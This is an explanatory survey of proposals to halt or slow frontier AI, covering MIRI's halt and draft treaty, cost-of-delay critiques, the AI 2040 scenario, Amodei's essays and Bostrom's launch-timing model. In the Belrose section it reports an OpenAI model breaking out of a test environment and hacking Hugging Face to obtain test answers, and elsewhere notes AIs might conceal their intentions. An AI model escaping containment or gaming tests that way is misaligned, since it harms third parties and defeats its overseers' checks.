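He wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters used for AI, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods improved. Militaries would get no exemption. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He added two days later that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first.

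When Yudkowsky began campaigning for a halt, he thought governments would almost certainly refuse. In the same addendum, he wrote that he had spent twenty years looking for other options because he didn't think a halt was really available.

### What would stop, and until when

MIRI set out its own call for a halt in a strategy update in January 2024. The update also described a fallback, an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later (MIRI, 2024). A communications strategy followed in May. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers with a large set of online answers, including *Resources for Chapter 13*. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a full treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

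| Date | Statement | What stops | Who must stop | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky in TIME | Large training runs and the clusters that run them | Everyone, including militaries | No stated end |
| January 2024 | MIRI, strategy | Progress toward smarter-than-human AI | Everyone, under an agreement between major governments | Understanding has "drastically changed" and developers can keep the systems from malicious or careless people |
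| May 2024 | MIRI, communications | Frontier AI development | Everyone | People know how to build it safely |
| September 2025 | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Advanced AI development | Everyone | "A long period of time" |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research leading toward superintelligence | The United States and China first, then other countries | Developers can proceed safely, "potentially decades" |

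The 2025 draft is by far the most exact. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations, forbids any run above 10²⁴, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The draft would therefore ban even a training run a tenth the size of GPT-4's. People could keep using existing AI, and inspectors could approve specialised runs for narrow medical purposes.

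The draft would require anyone owning more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to move them to a monitored site. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers use for training. At half speed, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the amount of computation that requires approval and about four years to reach the forbidden amount. A small secret cluster could therefore do some unapproved training but not a frontier run. The draft also restricts research because better algorithms would gradually make such clusters more dangerous.

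The plan looks a lot like the chip controls and inspections that Bill Hibbard proposed on the SL4 list in 2003, but it leaves out his required goal for AIs, which Yudkowsky had attacked.

### What MIRI says changed

In the January 2024 update, MIRI said that until recently it had put much more hope in alignment, because an agreement had seemed so hard to reach and enforce. It changed its mind because it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that governments might act.

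There also seemed to be less time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some at MIRI had expected. When the institute polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that human-level general AI was nine years away.

The public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. The article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, had issued their own warnings. At a Senate forum that MIRI's chief executive attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

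Yudkowsky's estimate of how dangerous an unaligned superintelligence would be had hardly changed, since he already considered extinction the default outcome in 2004. But his estimate of the chance that somebody would align it in time had fallen sharply. MIRI's estimate of the chance of a working halt had risen, but only from a very low level. MIRI wrote, "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", and added that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

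A person who loses hope in alignment could come to see a halt as worth attempting, even if it is still unlikely to succeed, without becoming any more optimistic about treaties. Under Yudkowsky's illustrative figures from 2001, an attempted halt needed at least a 78 percent chance of success, because careful developers were far less likely to kill everyone than careless ones. If the risk of extinction is instead 95 percent with careful developers and 97 percent with careless ones, a chance of just over 2 percent is enough.

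In a comment on the update, a defender of MIRI's strategy wrote that without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Another reader doubted the premise, observing that perhaps ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem and that science sometimes advances suddenly. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities because she expected more from technical research that could support regulation, and from persuading decision-makers in the laboratories, than from a public campaign over the next few years.

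The political opportunity for a halt has since grown. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), reports an op-ed in The Hill that urged the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt. Later that year, MIRI pointed to calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. A slowdown is a much smaller request than MIRI's, though, and Scher and colleagues had acknowledged that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist.

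### Which goals stayed

In footnotes to both of its 2024 strategy statements, MIRI supported developing superintelligence eventually. In January it wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never did so. In May MIRI (2024) wrote that failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would "squander a great deal of potential". Yudkowsky and Soares took the same position after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, describing themselves as technophiles in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. Adler, reviewing the book, thought readers might be surprised that the two men want superintelligence within the coming decades.

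They also kept the hope of settling space. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another of the online answers, says that humanity's descendants should be free to "become whatever they wish to be, explore the stars", and build a civilisation there.

In 2001 Yudkowsky promised "life without bound, without end". The 2024 statements and these answers mention prosperity, flourishing and people who deserve to live, but not a cure for ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares do favour research on uploading, which could let people outlive their bodies, but they recommend it as a way to get better alignment researchers. MIRI therefore argues for a halt without either relying on the goal of ending death or rejecting it. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing for policymakers and the general public, who might find immortality eccentric, so the omission is weak evidence that they stopped wanting to end death.

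Yudkowsky lost one of his old reasons for haste when he changed a prediction. In 2000 he thought that building a superintelligence might be a goal worth sharing even if it was certain to exterminate humanity, because something greater would replace us. He and Soares still like the idea of minds that surpass humans, but they expect a superintelligence built with present methods to fill the galaxies with something lifeless, and they doubt that it would necessarily be conscious. If they are right, someone who regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs has as much reason to want a halt as someone who cares only about humans.

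Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the precautionary principle and say they support most technology. Scher and colleagues agree that bans are not usually the best response to dangerous technologies. All of them could accept much of what More wrote about biotechnology, but they disagree with him about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone.

The title of Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* suggests that the warnings are a cover for another programme. The goals are public but easy to miss. MIRI put them in footnotes, and Yudkowsky and Soares kept their views on successor minds out of the main body of the book because they didn't consider those views important to its argument. The argument doesn't depend on them, since a reader who wants no posthuman future at all can still accept the case for a ban. But that reader might want to know that the people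 proposing the ban hope it will end.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why humanity couldn't accept the human condition, with no advanced AI, no mind uploading and lives of about a century, and said that even Yudkowsky would not go that far. H.F. later decided that stopping technology permanently was unrealistic.

Whether a transhumanist should support a halt depends mostly on the odds of a good future without one, so two people who want the same future can disagree about it. Someone who expects a pause to raise the chance of a good future from 70 to 80 percent should accept at most a 12.5 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent. The limit rises to 80 percent for someone who expects a pause to raise the chance from 5 to 25 percent.

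### Smarter people before smarter machines

According to the 2024 update, MIRI leaders Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to use a halt to make some people considerably smarter and let them work on alignment. They think humanity should not attempt alignment at all at its present level of intelligence.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that scientists normally cling to wrong theories until experiments force them to let go. That is tolerable in chemistry, where one alchemist's mistake doesn't kill everyone, but a mistake about superintelligence might. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, which shows that some people can find the right answer without repeated failures. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and expect a plan to work only when it would.

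Other researchers hope to have AIs solve alignment instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. People with enhanced intelligence would begin with roughly the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They might still try to seize power, so Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise intelligence slowly, choose people who are visibly altruistic and put them in well-designed institutions.

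Progress in human enhancement is also easier to judge. MIRI accepts that regulators might struggle to tell when AI had become safe enough for development to continue. It is much easier to tell whether a person has become better at mathematics, and a mistake would do far less harm.

For a transhumanist, then, a halt changes the order of two old ambitions by putting human enhancement before superintelligence. Den Otter and Eugen Leitl argued for that order on the mailing lists around 2000, and Yudkowsky saw the appeal of enhancement by 2002. He and Soares don't expect enhanced people to compete with a superintelligence, and *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* calls that project "doomed".

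Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that more geniuses would help. In a 2025 discussion, he argued that most existing geniuses don't work on alignment, and that geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. Having more of them might bring the same disaster sooner. Nobody yet knows how to select embryos for good judgement as well as intelligence, and even if that were possible, parents might not choose to do it.

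His objection is strong if enhancement happens during an AI race, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the race has to stop first. During a halt, most new geniuses could not lawfully work on more powerful AI. But a few might still discover cheaper ways to train it, which would make the halt harder to enforce.

Timing is also a problem. Children born from selected embryos would need about two decades to grow up, and the authors think they might then need years or decades to do the research. Byrnes understood Yudkowsky to believe that a halt could provide at most an extra decade or two. If so, embryo selection would probably take too long, and the plan would need uploading or some way of enhancing adults. The authors admit that it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and they want people to look for other routes as well.

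### How the halt would end

A critic can reasonably ask who would ever declare superintelligence safe. Under the 2025 draft, every member of an executive council, initially the United States and China, must agree to any fundamental change. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place after the other was ready to proceed. The parties would review the agreement every three years. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence. These rules make cheating difficult but also give a cautious government a very powerful veto.

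Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no monitoring regime could last forever, because researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or somebody would evade the ban. They think that a permanent halt would probably require "draconian control" of what people think and do, and that it would be a poor choice even without such control. Their argument gives some reassurance against permanent stagnation, but it also means that the halt might collapse before anyone had learned how to build superintelligence safely. They want an "off-ramp" and have suggested one, but they cannot say when it would be ready.

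### People who would die during the halt

In 2000 Yudkowsky cited his living grandparents as a reason for haste. In the TIME article he still argued from the lives of people he loved, but he now expected AI to kill them. He wrote about his partner's daughter, who had just lost her first tooth and who he feared would never grow up.

Many people would nevertheless die because of a long halt if AI could otherwise have ended death. About 62 million people die each year, or about 1.9 billion over thirty years. If only people alive today count, a thirty-year halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 23 percentage points to save more of them than would die because of it. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate that the risk is more than 95 percent could easily believe that a halt would reduce it by that much.

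Scher and colleagues go further, arguing that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable and would justify stopping for decades. But by the same count, eliminating a 10 percent risk is worth only about thirteen years. Their conclusion needs a further premise, such as that future generations matter or that AI would do much less for medicine. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a rival view that the risk of an AI takeover is somewhere between 1 and 40 percent and that many partial measures would be better than relying entirely on a halt. Even if the risk were 40 percent, a thirty-year halt would have to remove more than half of it to be worthwhile by this count.

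Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they care about both people now alive and the long-term future, and that backing off is best for both. This is true if the danger is as great as they estimate. Scher and colleagues admit that people would forgo beneficial AI under their agreement, but the medical exception would preserve some of the benefits. In 2023 Yudkowsky had considered a similar exception for AIs trained only on biology, and said he would drop it at once if it complicated the moratorium.

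### Why not sooner?

Wei Dai had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, and he returned to the dispute in 2025 in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He thought MIRI's plan of around 2013, to build a Friendly AI that would transform the world, was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team could never be sure it had found every hidden problem, so it would either never launch its AI, making the plan pointless, or launch it recklessly. Success would also have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have agreed to.

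Dai's most serious charge is that the plan inspired competitors, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it very hard for people calling for a pause to attract attention or money. He had proposed in 2004 that the institute publicise the danger and study ways to increase human intelligence, which is close to what it does now.

Byrnes replied that publicising superintelligence and trying to build it were separate decisions. He thought DeepMind's founders had probably heard about the idea through the publicity, which Dai himself had favoured, and that their hurry did not come from expecting MIRI to succeed. Another participant, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, remembered the institute as trying to solve alignment and build up the field, not to launch an AI itself. Others cited older statements in which Yudkowsky plainly talked about building one. Byrnes also thought the plan's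 defenders had always known it was bad but believed the alternatives were worse.

Yudkowsky explained in 2023 that he had never thought a worldwide ban was achievable. That may have been right in 2013, a decade before ChatGPT persuaded many people that powerful AI was close. But MIRI had done little to find out whether one was. It had mostly addressed technical audiences, and when it finally spoke to the public, it was surprised by how many people responded that perhaps nobody should build powerful AI.

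## Cost-of-delay arguments against the pause proposals of 2023 and after

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that Yudkowsky declined to sign, came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

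The Future of Life Institute wanted to pause only the largest AI training runs, which very few developers could carry out, and not AI work in general. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could keep systems already on the market. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments combining DNA from different organisms agreed on rules before resuming work. The institute thought this had sped up progress in biotechnology, so it hoped a pause might eventually bring the benefits of AI sooner.

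The length of the pause was less clear than "six months" suggests, because the letter also said that powerful AI should be developed only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The institute admitted that the necessary work on governance would take longer than six months. Critics could therefore attack a short pause, which would sacrifice little, or an open-ended one, which might sacrifice a great deal. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed, but the leading laboratories went on to train larger models.

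### The charge of murder

Within days, an essay by Pessimists Archive called the letter "ethically ruinous" and predicted that a pause would lead to the deaths of people whom new drugs could save. It also compared Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who forecast mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The famines never came, but fear of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. The comparison is a fair warning that frightened governments can do terrible things. But it counts much more against coercion on that scale than against six months without larger training runs, and Ehrlich's mistake about food is hardly evidence about AI.

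Marc Andreessen, a technology investor and cofounder of Netscape, made the charge more bluntly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted his claims that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported his view that medicine was in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. TechRadar quotes him listing car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire as other causes of preventable deaths.

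These examples weaken his case because their benefits are much smaller than those of ending ageing. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If a pause delayed the end of all road deaths by a year, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.015 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost to the delay. That is a fiftieth of the reduction needed if AI would end every kind of death. Self-driving software was also not the kind of system the institute wanted to pause.

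A second Fortune (2023) article asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. Even if he is right that any slowdown would lead to some deaths, a slowdown could still prevent more.

### A temporary pause that becomes indefinite

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who had worked on AI forecasting, made a more careful argument in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but he thought a campaign for one might lead to a much longer one. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years.

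Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban AI development outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary measure, as with Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, as he thought had roughly happened with nuclear power in the United States.

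He expected a pause on AI to continue by default, because he saw no way to prove that a new system was safe. The main worry is that an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Developers would meanwhile accumulate better computers, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Governments that foresaw this jump would hesitate to lift the pause, and the jump would grow as they waited.

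He thought that maintaining the pause for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. Training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. MIRI's later draft treaty would forbid training only above that level, so a system that obeyed the limit might still be dangerous. Even if a ban on making computer hardware made hardware about ten times more expensive, the normal fall in prices could cancel the increase within a decade. Better algorithms come from small experiments and shared ideas, so suppressing them would mean policing what people tell each other.

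One reader replied that governments would almost certainly rather give up a pause than accept totalitarianism. If so, the pause would fail, as Barnett said, without producing the tyranny he feared. He had anticipated this objection, writing that the need for a world government counts against an indefinite pause whether it makes the pause impossible or only terrible.

Barnett also argued that delay would put off great prosperity and cures for ageing and disease. He doubted the assumptions behind Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk justifies a very long delay. One was that our descendants would build an equally good civilisation however long they waited. Barnett argued that if human values are so fragile that a badly designed AI would destroy them, thousands of years of cultural change might destroy them too.

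This objection applies to delays of many centuries, since values have little time to change in ten or twenty years. He also mentioned a permanent halt but did not find it particularly plausible.

His examples also include moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA that the Future of Life Institute cited. AI has many more paying customers than human cloning, and they would press governments to lift a ban.

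### Belrose's argument from safety

In the same debate, Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She mentioned the benefits of AI mainly as a reason for countries to refuse a treaty or cheat on it, and did not count the people who would die waiting for cures.

She thought researchers make AI safe by testing it, noticing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would confine them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align quite well. She cited the years before GPT-3 as evidence. Safety researchers then had no general-purpose systems to study and relied on theory, which she judged had achieved very little.

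A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capability. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after a twenty-year pause. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train far stronger systems almost immediately and would have little time to correct mistakes. By then, the least cautious researchers would have moved to countries that had not joined the pause.

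David Manheim, another participant, objected that Belrose was attacking a temporary pause by a few countries, while he wanted a stopgap that would lead to lasting international rules. Belrose answered that the stopgap might never lead to such rules, which would leave the world with the kind of pause she feared.

Later events give Belrose's argument mixed support. Researchers learned things from stronger models that they could not have learned from GPT-4, and some of these were alarming. In 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to its test. Developers could study and correct that failure, as she would expect, but they could not correct one that an AI concealed.

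Belrose added that she would oppose even a worldwide pause that achieved its aims, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny too likely. More, in 2000, would also have refused a treaty that worked, but Belrose's reason concerned political freedom and humanity's long-term survival, and someone with no hope of living longer or becoming posthuman could share it.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

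In 2025 Barnett cofounded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, went beyond opposing a long pause and argued for faster development. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably predict how a policy will affect the world over millions of years, so people should judge AI policy by its effects over the next few decades.
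2. An AI that destroyed humanity would probably survive and build its own civilisation. An asteroid might leave the universe empty, but AI would not.
3. The danger is therefore mainly to the eight billion people now alive, and people should weigh it against the lives AI could save.
4. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to cure ageing.
5. The chance that AI will cause extinction is very low, and delay would hardly reduce it.
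6. So people should speed AI up.

Barnett accepted that some delays would be worthwhile. He would wait a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would not wait a decade to lower it by one. He wrote that nearly a billion people who might have lived would die in that decade. At current rates the number is closer to 620 million, but this doesn't change his conclusion, since one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million lives. Many supporters of a pause could agree with him about both cases, but they disagree with premise 5.

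He defended that premise by arguing that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, noticed problems and fixed them. Recent AI models had also become better at doing what users want, and he saw no evidence that their good behaviour was deceptive. One reader pointed out that people find it harder to adapt to a technology that changes very quickly. If widespread use makes AI safe, that is a reason to let AI development continue but a poor reason to speed it up.

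Premise 2 resembles Moravec's view, familiar on the extropians list, that intelligent machines would be humanity's children. It is comforting only if the machines' lives would be worth living. Barnett thought that people who doubt machines could be conscious are confused about consciousness, but a conscious machine civilisation could still be full of suffering. He might reply that nobody can predict whether it would be, but then nobody can count on it to be good either.

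Premise 4 is about a system's ability to cure ageing, but such a system will do so only if its developers have given it suitable aims, and they may need extra time to learn how.

Barnett now has a financial interest in faster AI, but he made many of the same arguments in 2023, before his company existed, so the company is unlikely to be their source.

### Could medical AI continue during a pause?

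Supporters of a pause respond to the charge that they would kill patients by saying that they do not want to stop medical AI. The Future of Life Institute states that it favours developing safe AI and that AI can bring "incredible benefits". In October 2025 it published a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Its introduction contrasts superintelligence with AI tools that could bring health and prosperity. Five Nobel laureates signed, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

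A reader replied to Barnett that much of AI's contribution to science had come from systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is quite different from the chatbots that worry people. The reader argued that society could speed up work on systems like AlphaFold while slowing down work on chatbots.

Barnett answered that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general-purpose AI agents able to replace workers in many jobs. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because those also depended on other industries, including large plants for making liquid helium. He expected that reversing ageing or preventing Alzheimer's disease would likewise take more than a better tool for designing molecules, because people or machines would have to run the trials, build the factories and deliver the treatments. He added that general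 agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

His answer is persuasive about ageing. If AI has to transform the whole economy before anyone can defeat ageing, narrow tools are no substitute, and a long pause might lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. But his answer doesn't work for the more modest claims about new drugs and safer cars.

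The loss from a pause also depends on when it begins. A long pause in 2023 would have held general-purpose AI at the level of GPT-4. The systems of 2026 are far more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that even if AI never improved beyond them, it would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. A later pause preserves more of the benefits, but it also lets developers build more dangerous systems first.

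### What changed after 2000

Max More and Ralph Merkle had already made many of the arguments in this debate. More accused people who held back of "complicity" in death, and Andreessen later called holding back murder. Belrose's list of the predicted effects of a partial pause repeats More and Merkle's warning that careful developers would stop and careless ones would carry on.

The proposals had become much more specific. Joy wanted to give up three whole fields because of machines nobody had built, while the Future of Life Institute wanted a few companies to postpone their next training runs. It was therefore fair to ask critics of the pause exactly which products it would delay.

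The people making the argument had changed too. The Extropy Institute was a small group with little to gain financially from AI. By 2026, investors and company founders were making its case about lost lives, and some of them stood to make fortunes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market worth $30 trillion. Financial gain is a third possible motive for opposing a halt, besides hope for a better future and doubt that a halt would work. Andreessen's manifesto is therefore weaker evidence of motive than More's essay, because an investor in AI might oppose a pause even if he expected no cures from AI.

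Andreessen and Barnett also promised less than More, who wanted an end to death and a species that could transcend its limits. They still hoped for very large medical advances, but they also wrote about safer roads, cheaper goods and a greater variety of products, and a voter who finds immortality strange can want all of these.

### Slowing down without giving up the benefits

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to put almost all advanced chips in data centres that both can inspect. They raise a shared limit on AI's abilities step by step, then stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of AIs at that level work on alignment before superintelligence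 arrives.

The authors expect people to get most of the benefits during the slowdown. In a footnote to the scenario, they estimate that the average person's real wealth would grow about 200-fold in the 2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and added that people have to avoid the risks if they want the growth. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, answered Andreessen in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote that if Andreessen wanted a cure for cancer by 2050, the plan would provide one by 2035.

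If superintelligence would otherwise have ended all death in 2030, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to save more lives than were lost during it. Kokotajlo thinks humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues, and puts the chance of a total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 percent. If both figures referred to extinction, the reduction would be at least 35 points. Fewer people would also die during the delay if AIs at the level of human experts cured many diseases before 2040. But this depends on keeping a vast number of such AIs under control, and a stricter halt like MIRI's would avoid the risk of losing control of them.

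Alexander also listed four dangers of going too slowly. The treaty might collapse, as arms-control agreements have. A country might train a dangerous AI on hidden chips, which he put at up to 1.5 percent of the total. Better technology would make cheating easier, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come during the delay. All of these threaten survival or the agreement itself. He did not list deaths from ageing, and mentioned ageing only to say that people would probably have conquered it by the time a longer delay became an issue. On that forecast, most people would not have to choose between safety and a longer life, which makes it easy for him to favour patience.

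Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew that governments might not listen, and put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was still worth recommending what would be good. Many of Joy's critics had treated such odds as a reason to drop the subject.

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the most prominent voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. By September he had decided that safety work could not keep up, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, responded favourably.

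Amodei described the harm of delay by recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He rejected stopping altogether, writing that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A treaty that bound every country would remove the second reason, which concerns feasibility, but not the first, which concerns values.

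Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled that he had trained as a biologist and moved into AI because he thought it would be the best way to speed up medicine. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers and governments can change the odds. He opposed a general pause but proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

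Even if AI would end all death, a 90-day wait, during which about 15 million people would die, would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points. Someone can therefore accept Amodei's waits while expecting each to reduce the risk only slightly. Karpf thought Amodei's concern might well be genuine but did not want the industry to regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. A modest slowdown could suit a company in the lead, particularly if its rivals had to slow down too. A long halt would harm it far more, so Amodei's opposition to one could come from his hopes for medicine, his fear of authoritarian governments or his company's interests. His essays do not show which of these matters most to him.

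## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In 2003 Bostrom argued briefly that people who give moral weight only to those already alive should care mostly about speed. In February 2026 he developed that argument over 45 pages in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Bostrom first rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette goes home safe, but nearly everyone now alive will die within a century if nothing changes. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient may live a few more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery might kill him at once, but success would give him many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, so he has to decide both whether and when to have the surgery.

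The analogy fits the people alive today, who are all going to die, better than it fits humanity, which is not terminally ill, so Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. He had planned to add an analysis from the impersonal view but left it out because the paper was already long. He wrote that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

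### The 97 percent figure

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

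If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Someone whose yearly risk of death stays at m can expect to live 1/m more years. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x)q₁/m₁, which is more if

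x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

The limit is 97.1 percent if m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and quality of life doesn't change. It rises to 98.6 percent if life becomes twice as good.

If AI only improved medicine and raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, m₁ would be 1/60 and the limit would fall to about 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. The very high figure therefore depends on superintelligence defeating ageing.

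When a reader objected to the 97 percent figure, Bostrom answered that it shows when life expectancy goes up, not how much risk is acceptable. At that level of risk, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies immediately, and life expectancy rises only because of the 3 percent chance of living 35 times as long. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. The figure also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, and people can usually wait.

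### How long to wait

In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction g each year. If the risk starts at p₀, then after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Bostrom finds the launch date that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy. They should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

which takes (1/r) ln(p₀/p*) years, or no time if the risk is already that low.

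If g is 10 percent, p* is about 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by a little under two percentage points, which no longer makes up for that year's deaths. The table gives the best waiting time for some of Bostrom's cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
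| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom has 14.3 years where the table above has 31.4, but his own formula gives the longer time.

In the model, both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch. If researchers halve the risk every year, they soon remove most of it. If they make no progress, waiting achieves nothing, so the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk, but never at 99 percent, which is above the limit of 97 percent. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

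Bostrom's rule is nearly the same as the one in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, but Bostrom in effect replaces Binder's 0.1 percent yearly chance that something other than AGI ends humanity with an individual's 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying. With safety improving by 10 percent a year in both models, this change alone raises the acceptable risk from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

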